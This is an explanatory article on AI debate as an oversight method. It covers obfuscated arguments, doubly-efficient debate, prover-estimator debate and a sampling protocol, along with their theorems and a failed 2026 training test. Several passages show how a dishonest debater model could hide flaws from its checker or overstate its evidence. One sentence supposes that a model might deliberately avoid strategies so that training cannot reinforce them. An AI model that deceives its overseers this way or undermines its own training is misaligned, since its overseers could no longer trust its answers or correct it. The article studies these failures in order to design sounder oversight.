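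### Why long honest arguments look the same

A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on each step being right would reject some honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano drew an honest argument tree for one of their physics questions, and it had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Another honest tree, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a leaf. If the judge had been asked about one of these claims, the honest side would probably have lost, because the claim's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it.

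Honest arguments get this long because experts don't usually reach their conclusions in steps a layperson can check. A physicist may recognise the right approach after solving hundreds of similar problems. To convince the judge, the physicist has to justify that intuition or build a longer argument without it. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could make a layperson equally confident in within a reasonable time.

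Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and another who says there must be one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to an error, obfuscated arguments win and the protocol loses soundness. If the judge rejects them all, the protocol loses completeness, because a dishonest debater can make the same vague complaint about an honest argument.

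One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may be right that an approach "feels messy", but the judge has no way to check that judgement.

### Why recursion and extra critics don't help

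Recursion saves effort in the prime-counting game because Bob knows which half of the range has the wrong count, but with an obfuscated argument he has to guess. If every round offers two subclaims and exactly one leads to the error, his chance of reaching it after 20 rounds is about one in a million. So the debate almost always ends at a true statement, which the judge may take as evidence that the whole argument is sound. Every round also lets the dishonest debater add another statement whose truth nobody can determine, which spreads the same error over twice as many places.

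A hundred critics who each followed a different path through this tree would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding the error. Adding critics helps if one of them knows something the others don't, but copies of the same model are likely to get stuck at the same point. They may all tell the judge that the conclusion is false, but because none of them can locate the error, a critic of their critiques has nothing specific to confirm.

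The difficulty also arises when models cooperate. In iterated amplification, a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for copies of itself to answer. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a split from a good one without examining the whole tree of sub-questions.

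### Doubly-efficient debate

A complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Barnes and Christiano note that both debaters could write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for errors. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a related idea called doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters need only a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

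In the simplest version, both debaters receive the same instructions for solving a problem. Alice follows them and writes down every step. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because each step depends on a limited number of earlier entries, an honest Bob can check the steps one at a time. For a computation of T steps, the debaters need time proportional to T log T, little more than the computation itself takes. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. When human judgements are always consistent, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

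This requirement would defeat the argument about RSA-2048. Alice could no longer just assert that an interval contains no factors. She would have to write out a check of every candidate, and there are far too many. But the honest debater's primality test fits in a record of manageable length.

Another protocol in the 2023 paper still uses recursion, halving the computation until one step is left. Bob can reliably pick the half with the error because the instructions determine what the computer's memory should contain at each point, and he can run them himself. Recursion is therefore safe in this case, but it becomes dangerous when the dishonest debater can invent subclaims that its opponent cannot check.

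The paper also covers judgements that vary from person to person, as human judgements usually do. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to what she estimated. With this kind of judgement, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time.

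The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly small changes in human judgement can affect the final answer. If the chance of a "yes" on each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than K points. But the constants in the published protocol are very large. With K equal to 1, Alice's estimate has to be within one 600th of the measured share, and the judge would need about 20 million ratings to check it.

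The debaters also lose the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that they open only one branch of the argument at each level. If an argument tree has four levels and ten subclaims per claim, Alice writes 40 subclaims in a recursive debate. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to write all 10,000 leaves, and Bob has to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a programmer making a large code change would need to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Two later protocols try to avoid this work by having the second debater estimate probabilities or sample claims.

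Doubly-efficient debate works only if a person could, in principle, check the whole written argument. Alice may come up with the argument herself, but it must be short enough for a person to check. This roughly matches the limit that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. In complexity terms, the protocol is limited to the class MA, the problems for which a judge with limited time and access to random choices can check a written proof. If a model reaches a correct answer through pattern recognition and has no such proof, the protocol can't reward it for giving that answer. The debaters also need to predict human judgement very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

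### Is obfuscation rare in practice?

In the 2020 trials, people could build obfuscated arguments for ordinary physics puzzles. This is evidence that such arguments wouldn't be rare in recursive debate, which might work well enough without a fix if they were. Similar arguments appeared in free-text debates, although it was less clear that they helped there, because the dishonest side had plenty of easier tricks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see these trials as a sign that debaters may naturally drift towards obfuscation in some settings. But the trials involved a small team and one kind of question, and the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

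Experiments with language models offer some support for the more optimistic view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which debate seemed to help judges answer questions from standard datasets more accurately. If obfuscation occurred in those debates, it wasn't common enough to cancel the benefit. But average accuracy doesn't show what a model would do if it had learned that obfuscation wins. Even if a model uses the tactic only occasionally at first, training will make it more common if an equally capable opponent can't answer it. Barnes and Christiano's discussion also raises the possibility that models would be better at obfuscation than people.

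The results so far therefore give stronger support for using debate to check a model that hasn't trained against the protocol than for using debate as the training reward. A more direct test would be to train a model to defend false answers and measure how often an equally capable opponent can identify a wrong step.

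## How does prover-estimator debate deal with flaws nobody can locate?

In the debates described so far, the second debater has to say where the first one went wrong. In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is inaccurate. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover can't do this reliably, so it gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument.

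Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer. Bugs are hard to find by reading, but a reviewer can often tell from the structure of the code where they are likely and ask for tests there. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, and its author probably doesn't know where they are either. A reviewer can be right to doubt every part of it a little, and the author can't show that any particular doubt is unreasonable.

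Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, and the correction changed the definition of stability and the size of the rewards.

### The rules and the rewards

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of rounds d, a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, and a number ρ that limits how fragile the prover's argument may be.

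The prover begins by answering the question yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes, and a random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1). The rounds then count down from d to 1, and each has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
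2. The estimator goes through the subclaims in order and gives a probability for each. A random draw after each estimate makes that subclaim true or false for the rest of the round, and the estimator can take the earlier draws into account.
3. The agreed rule turns the drawn answers into a verdict on the claim, and the prover collects its reward for the round.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim. The estimator's probability for it carries over.

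In round k, the prover's reward is

(1/ρ^k) × a × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. The value of a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

These rewards test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a claim a 60% chance and then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 90%. A prover that said "too low" gains 0.3 on average, before the weight 1/ρ^k. This requires no human review. The human judge only decides whether the last claim is true, and the prover then receives a × (verdict − p) at full weight.

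For this last step, the prover also has to supply the evidence the claim refers to. It does so without seeing the rest of the debate, like the saved copy in cross-examination.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and exactly one is false. Both models know that the claim is false, but they can only guess which subclaim is false. The debate has two rounds, and the prover splits its chosen subclaim into ten more in the same way. An argument of this form needs ρ = 10, so the weights are 1/1,000 for the opening, 1/100 for round 2, 1/10 for round 1 and 1 for the judge's verdict.

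The estimator has determined that the claim is false and gives it a 0% chance of being true. In round 2, it gives each subclaim a 90% chance, because one of the ten is false and each is equally likely to be that one. It also makes the estimates depend on each other, so if the first nine subclaims are drawn as true, the tenth gets 0%. Exactly one subclaim therefore always comes out false, which agrees with the 0% for the whole claim. If the estimates had been independent, all ten subclaims would have come out true 35% of the time, and answering "too low" would have gained the prover 0.0035 on average.

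The prover now picks a subclaim. It has probably picked a true one, so the estimate of 90% is off by 1/10. When the prover splits this subclaim, the estimator reasons that there is a 10% chance that one of the ten parts is false, and gives each part 99%. The prover picks again, probably another true statement, and the estimate is now off by only 1/100. Suppose the prover says "too low" every time:

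| Stage | Weight | Estimate for the claim | Prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1/100 | 0% | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1/10 | 90% | +0.01 in 90% of debates, −0.09 in 10% |
| Judge's verdict | 1 | 99% | +0.01 in 99% of debates, −0.99 in 1% |

The average is zero at every stage. In an ordinary recursive debate, the opponent would have to find the false statement among 100 and would lose 99% of the time. Here the estimator can't find it either, but it loses nothing on average, and each further round of obfuscation brings its estimates closer to the truth.

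If the prover had honestly answered no, it would have received a reward of 0.001 from the opening every time. Honesty therefore has the higher average reward, but the advantage is small compared with the gains and losses in single debates. The dishonest prover gains 0.02, twenty times the honest reward, in 89% of debates, and only rare large losses cancel these gains. A batch of 30 debates has a 74% chance of containing no loss at the judge's verdict. Training on small batches could therefore make lying look better rewarded than honesty, even though the theory is right about the average.

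### What stability means, and what changed in 2026

An honest prover faces the opposite danger, an estimator that lies by small amounts. Suppose the claim holds only if all ten subclaims are true, and they all are. The estimator can still give each subclaim a 90% probability and arrange its estimates so that exactly one is always false. The claim then always comes out false, even though each estimate is off by only ten percentage points.

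Stability limits this kind of damage. The corrected version defines it in terms of marginal probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is the chance the estimator gives it, averaged over the possible outcomes of the other subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of its conclusion must be within ρε of the truth whenever every marginal probability is within ε of the truth.

When all ten subclaims have to be true, ρ is 10, since errors of 0.1 on each can add up to an error of 1 in the conclusion. Li and colleagues show that ρ is n for any number n of subclaims that must all be true. A vote is far more robust. If at least six of ten subclaims have to be true and all ten are, the estimator has to make five fail at once to overturn the conclusion. With errors of 0.1 on each subclaim, it can do that at most 20% of the time, so ρ is 2.

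The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, meaning the estimator's probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. Suppose an estimator gives a 90% chance that all ten subclaims are true and a 10% chance that all ten are false. Each marginal probability is off by 0.1, and so is the conclusion. But once the first subclaim comes out false, the estimator gives the second a 0% chance of being true, which is off by 1. The 2025 definition excluded this estimator because it covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right. An estimator whose conditional probabilities were each off by at most 0.1 could overturn the vote at most 0.2% of the time.

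The same vote therefore looked much more robust under the old definition than under the new one. The 2025 version could assume a ρ below 1, so that errors shrank between the subclaims and the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, because the estimator can always make its errors coincide. The errors that matter are those in the subclaims' marginal probabilities, because the honest prover in the corrected proof looks for the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

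### Why the rewards grow from round to round

For the stable vote with ρ = 2 and two rounds of debate, the weights are now 1/8 for the opening, then 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The claim and all its subclaims at both levels are true, and the prover honestly answers yes. The estimator lies and gives the claim 0%, so the prover does not get its opening reward of 1/8.

The prover says "too low". If the estimator now gives truthful estimates for the ten subclaims, the verdict is "true" and the prover earns 1/4. To avoid this, the estimator has to keep lying, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the first five subclaims or the last five fail. The claim then comes out false, matching the 0%, and the prover earns nothing in this round. But every subclaim has a marginal probability of 50%, so the estimator is off by 1/2 on whichever one the prover picks.

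In the next round, the estimator can admit the truth and lose 1/2 × 1/2, again 1/4. Or it can hide the error once more by estimating 75% for each of the ten parts of the chosen subclaim. The judge then finds that the last claim is true, and the estimator loses 1 × 1/4.

The lie lowers the estimator's score by 1/4 at whichever level it ends, which is more than the 1/8 the estimator gained from it. At each level, the estimator can shrink its error by at most a factor of ρ, and the rewards grow by the same factor to compensate. If every reward had the opening's weight of 1/8, the estimator could reduce its loss to 1/32 by hiding the lie twice, and would gain overall from lying. In general, an initial error of e changes the estimator's score by at most e × (1/ρ^(d+1) − 1/ρ^d), which is a loss whenever ρ is greater than 1.

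### What the theorem guarantees

By the completeness half of the theorem, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim it uses and its argument is ρ-stable at every level. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has.

For every prover, the soundness half guarantees an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus an error allowance η. A smaller η requires more computation from the estimator. This bound holds even if the prover's argument is unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims, so the prover cannot exceed it by using an obfuscated argument.

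The difference between the two halves determines how much a prover gains from honesty. With three subclaims per claim and six levels, there are 729 leaves. If two of the three subclaims are enough and all three are true, ρ is 1.5, and an honest prover earns at least 0.059. A prover that answers 70% of the questions correctly earns at most 0.041 plus η. The gap between these bounds is about 0.018 minus η.

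If all three subclaims have to be true, ρ is 3 and the honest reward falls to 1/2,187. The gap is then about 0.00014. An opponent in an ordinary recursive debate who picked subclaims at random would do no worse, since it would reach a single false leaf once in 729 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues care about the size of the gap because a guarantee that honesty earns slightly more is of little use if training needs an enormous number of debates to detect the difference.

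They also point out that developers could judge whether training has succeeded by the prover's average reward. If the prover has no stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, its reward will stay below a known threshold. But this only works while the estimator plays well. The theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists for each prover, so a high reward against a weak estimator is not evidence of honesty.

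### Estimates the prover can't tell from the truth

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to construct a good estimator for any given prover. They start with one that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Then they compare its estimates with the truth over many questions and look for a pattern in the prover's behaviour that separates the two. The prover might, for instance, say "too high" mostly about false subclaims. Its remarks then contain information the estimator hasn't used, so they adjust the estimates to include it. They repeat this until no pattern separates the estimates from the truth by more than a small amount δ. The method is online gradient descent, a standard way of correcting estimates step by step, and known results show that it ends after a number of corrections that grows with 1/δ².

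The finished estimator may still be wrong about many subclaims, but the prover can't tell in which direction, so the prover earns less than 2δ per round on average. Similarly, if it rains on 30% of a set of days that look alike to everyone, a forecast of 30% will be wrong about each day, but nobody with the same information can profit by betting against it.

That leaves only the opening reward. The prover can't tell the random draw from the correct answer either, so its answer matches the two about equally often. This is why the bound includes how often the prover answers correctly.

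Nobody could build the estimator this way, because every comparison uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The construction shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to produce it without those answers.

Whether the estimator is "fairly small" depends on q, the number of subclaims. It keeps a probability for every combination of answers to them, and the bound on its size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for q = 2 and about 10.7 billion for q = 10. Each additional subclaim multiplies this factor by more than eight, so the design only makes sense if q stays small while the tree grows deeper.

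The bound also grows with the length of the question, with d² and with 1/η². In the example with 729 leaves, if η is 0.005, well below the gap of 0.018, the three factors that depend on q, d and η multiply to about 2.2 billion, so checking all 729 leaves would take far less work. But with three subclaims and ρ = 1.5, each extra level triples the number of leaves and multiplies 1/η² by only 2.25, if η shrinks along with the honest reward. On large trees, the bound guarantees less work than checking every leaf only if ρ² is smaller than q. A vote over many subclaims can meet this condition, but an argument in which every step has to hold never does.

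These figures come from an upper bound, and a trained neural network may need much less. But they show that "comparable effort", the phrase Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for the two debaters, describes how the required effort grows, not how much is needed on a problem of ordinary size.

### Correct arguments that are too fragile

An estimator can defeat a fragile argument by slightly doubting every part, whether or not the argument is correct. If a physicist's conclusion depends on 30 claims, all of which must be true, an estimator that lowers its probability for each claim by a little over three percentage points can deny the conclusion altogether. Setting ρ at 30 would still let the honest prover win, but only for a tiny reward, and with a smaller ρ the prover is not guaranteed to win.

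Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as a loss of usefulness. They outline how a developer might rely on this protocol to argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. They say the protocol returns no answer on unstable questions, which does no harm as long as there aren't too many of them. They couldn't say how a developer would show that stability holds, and left that part of their argument without evidence.

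Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some benefit in the restriction, because when each judgement is uncertain, an argument that collapses after one small change is unreliable anyway. Similarly, people who combine the results of many scientific studies often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and they distrust it if it does. This reasoning is convincing for reviews of evidence, but much less so for a mathematical proof, where the conclusion depends on every step and all the steps may be right.

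They suggest obtaining stability by supporting each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In the pull request, the programmer would write enough overlapping tests that the code still looks correct when a reviewer doubts any one of them. The new risk is that the evidence may not be independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset count as ten votes but fail together. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so someone has to establish it another way. A mistake there could make the vote produce a wrong answer, which would affect safety as well as usefulness.

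Barnes praised the mathematics but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute thought that most people who knew about obfuscation should still change their views significantly, because the paper shows that obfuscation need only affect completeness.

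Barnes is right about the examples, since the honest physics arguments were long chains in which small errors add up. But the protocol improves on a judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated, because it protects every stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer, however complicated it looks. Barnes would like a protocol that also accepts unstable arguments when the debaters would quickly see which branch contained a flaw if there were one. For example, an expert checking a proof of a primality test has mathematical concepts that make it easy to tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, even if the fully written-out proof is long.

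### Averages, best replies and shared knowledge

The soundness guarantee requires the estimator to be hard to beat on average across the training questions, so it may still do badly on a particular one. This is enough to make honesty the better policy for a model that can't predict where the estimator is weak. It isn't enough for a user to trust the verdict in a single debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't prove that the judge can always tell who is right.

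The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. The proof depends on this order because an honest prover does well against every estimator, so it can safely commit. The estimator is built by correcting one particular prover's errors and may be useless against another. The prover keeps changing during training, so the estimator has to keep adapting to it.

If training gets close to such an equilibrium, the proof bounds the prover's error rate. Suppose the prover can answer all the subclaims on 99% of questions, and its arguments are stable on 99% of them. Suppose also that η is 1% of the honest reward, and that neither model could improve its score by more than 1% of that reward. Then fewer than 5% of the prover's answers are wrong.

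Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether training will reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. Known methods find these equilibria quickly in small games whose strategies fit into a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. A model may also be slow to turn what it knows from experience into step-by-step arguments. And it might deliberately avoid high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They propose, as one check, freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the prover was already playing as well as it could.

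The estimator must also know about as much as the prover. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought a prover couldn't hide much from a similar model that can read its reasoning or its context. He expected a stronger or very different prover to have arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

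Terms that change meaning are another weakness, as they were in the iceberg debate. The judge sees only the last claim and won't notice if two subclaims use a term differently. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination avoids this failure while prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope for a protocol that combines the two. Evaluating the prover without context at the end holds only the basic evidence in place, so the wording of the subclaims above it can still vary.

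### Advice for experiments and a first test

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend keeping a few features of the protocol, although they don't expect anyone to train models on its exact form. The debaters should have different jobs, with the prover proposing and defending a solution while the estimator looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. The estimator should give its uncertainty as numbers, taken either from repeated samples or from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. Both models could go through an argument step by step and mark whether each claim seems true, so that researchers can compare their estimates. The estimator should also receive several training updates for every update of the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an opponent that has adapted to it.

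Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models this way in *When Debate Fails*. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One, the prover, split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimated how likely each subclaim was to be true. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. The estimator was updated after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches.

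Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from batch to batch. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days to complete 120 batches. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

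Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory aren't necessarily something a model can learn, and they regard the failure as structural, not just a matter of scale. Their results support the first point better than the second. The prover barely changed, so we can't tell where the incentives would have led it. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026 and too weak to produce sensible subclaims.

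Guan and Hou also used different rewards from those in the paper. They trained the estimator on the correct answer to each subclaim, as given by the larger models, and penalised the squared error of its probabilities. In the original game, the estimator loses what the prover gains, and the judge supplies a single answer at the end. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow to save computation and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They acknowledge that the test therefore provides no evidence about obfuscation itself. For later work, they suggest training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate before letting the prover adapt to it.

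Irving has said that most experiments since 2020 were too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that the field needs datasets designed to provoke them. Pfau proposed a dataset for testing how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue about whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another theorem. They would see the proof, but the judge wouldn't. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

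## Can the second debater sample claims instead of judging them?

The estimator has to give a sensible probability for every subclaim, and Guan and Hou could not train a model to do this. In 2026, Li and colleagues, three of whom had found the error in the original estimator theorem, proposed a protocol in which the second debater doesn't have to estimate these probabilities. Instead, it works out how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion and draws one at random, and the debate continues from there. If the conclusion is false, the draw has a known minimum chance of landing on a false subclaim, even if nobody can tell which subclaims are false.

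### The rules

Everyone agrees beforehand on the number of rounds d, on a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, and on a limit ρ. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the claim. If they don't, she loses.
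2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, he shows this and she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. It becomes the next claim, and Alice has to stand by her answer to it.

After d rounds, the human judges the last claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

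### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues return to their example of an AI agent doing social science. The agent's paper relies on a statistical assumption, which Alice defends by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and at least 50 subclaims must be true for her claim to hold.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 papers agree. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers agree, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without reading any of the papers first, and his chance of picking a false claim is at least 17/66, or about 26%. He ignores the other 33 papers because lying about those would only weaken Alice's case.

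Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers agree. If one of them were false, she would lose the majority, but a random draw might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob points this out and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction on arguments built from imprecise human judgements.

For a majority vote, the sensitivity is the number of papers Alice counts in her favour divided by the number that would have to be false for her to lose the majority. With 66 papers it is 66/17, or 3.88, and with 65 it is 65/16, or 4.06. If the limit ρ is 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers, and she loses with 65 even though that is a genuine majority.

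### The linear program behind the weights

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. It comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to look at. Take Alice's answers as given. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all her answers in the set would reverse the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

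maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every subclaim i

The value is high when many small, separate changes would each overturn the conclusion. If Alice claims exactly 50 papers, each is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Bob can show the judge this list as evidence, and a computer can check it.

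Every linear program has a partner, its dual. Here the dual puts weights t_i of zero or more on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, subject to Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive block B

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing and the second as hitting. The two have the same optimum. Bob solves the dual and draws each subclaim in proportion to its weight t_i. With 66 papers, he gives each a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Any sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so the block's weight is at least 1. All the weights again add up to 66/17.

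The weights can differ. Suppose a drug counts as safe and effective if a toxicity study is sound and at least two of three trials show a benefit, and Alice says that the toxicity study is sound and all three trials show a benefit. The toxicity study alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of trials. Bob gives the toxicity study a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so he draws the toxicity study 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If the conclusion is wrong, either the toxicity study is unsound or at least two trials show no benefit, and in both cases he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false answer. If he drew each study with equal probability, he would find an unsound toxicity study only 25% of the time.

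The idea is older than AI debate. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), in 2008 Scott Aaronson introduced a measure closely related to fractional block sensitivity. It counts the queries a randomised verifier needs on average to check a claimed input. Tal (2013) and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016) introduced fractional block sensitivity itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that fractional block sensitivity equals the stability bound in their protocol, so the estimator and the sampler can handle the same arguments.

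### Why the chance of a catch is at least 1/ρ^d

If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, then her subclaim answers give the wrong conclusion under the agreed rule, while the correct subclaim answers would give the right one. Reversing exactly her false subclaim answers would therefore reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block.

The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, since Alice would otherwise have lost already. Bob therefore draws one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, she has to defend that answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. The judge then checks the last claim. Bob doesn't need to know which block contains the lies, because the weights cover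 every possible block.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each run. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. Repeating the debate about 190 times gives a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. Each run uses one human judgement, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves.

The number of runs depends heavily on how clear the majority is. This table assumes that Alice claims the same number of papers or subclaims at all three levels:

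| Subclaims Alice says are true, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Runs for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 374,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 485 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 174 |
| 90 | 41 | 2.20 | 31 |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 22 |

These figures assume a judge who never makes a random mistake. If the judge gets 1% of the last claims wrong, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. The developer would then have to compare the number of losses with the number expected from mistakes alone, which takes more runs. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, so their theorem doesn't cover this case.

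### Comparison with the estimator version

The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Bob's 1/ρ^d holds for every question separately, which makes it a worst-case guarantee.

When Bob samples, he also uses the same method against every Alice and has nothing to learn, whereas the estimator has to adapt to its opponent in its Stackelberg equilibrium. The sampler can also handle much wider arguments. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which has 90 digits for 99 subclaims, while the sampler only has to divide 66 by 17.

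Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This holds exactly for an Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, because she wins every time whatever Bob does. For Bob, it holds only approximately, and only when the debate is repeated. In a single run, a Bob who knew where the lie was would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. Over enough runs, random drawing catches a wrong answer almost every time, so any other strategy could do only slightly better.

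The claim also depends on Alice having a stable argument. Suppose 55 of the 99 papers agree and the judge checks the chosen paper directly, in a single round. A majority does support the assumption, but an honest Alice loses because 55/6 is far above 4. If she exaggerates and says that 66 agree, she passes the check and loses only when Bob draws one of the 11 papers she added, so she wins five runs out of six. A developer who rewarded each run separately would be teaching her to overstate her evidence. Deciding the outcome from 17 runs together would reduce the chance that her exaggeration would go undetected to under 5%, but the correct answer would still lose.

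In both versions, the number of debates needed to reliably distinguish a lie from the truth during training also grows with ρ^d. In the three-round example, a careful liar can win up to 63 of 64 runs. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so the claim that training would be more stable than with the estimator is still a prediction.

### No protocol can do much better with a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given argument tree, no other way of checking can use far fewer judgements. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and puts m questions to human judgement.

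If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then however the checker distributes its questions, some set of leaves gets at most a 1/ρ^d share of them and would overturn the conclusion if its answers were reversed. If people judged exactly those leaves the other way, the correct conclusion would be reversed, but the checker could detect this only by asking about one of them. With m questions, the probability of that is at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least 95% of the time under both the original and the reversed judgments, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58, about a third of the 190 that the protocol uses.

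This result assumes that each leaf is a different question, since one answer would otherwise settle several leaves. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say about a leaf is to ask them. The theorem takes the tree as given, so a different argument for the same claim might take less work to check.

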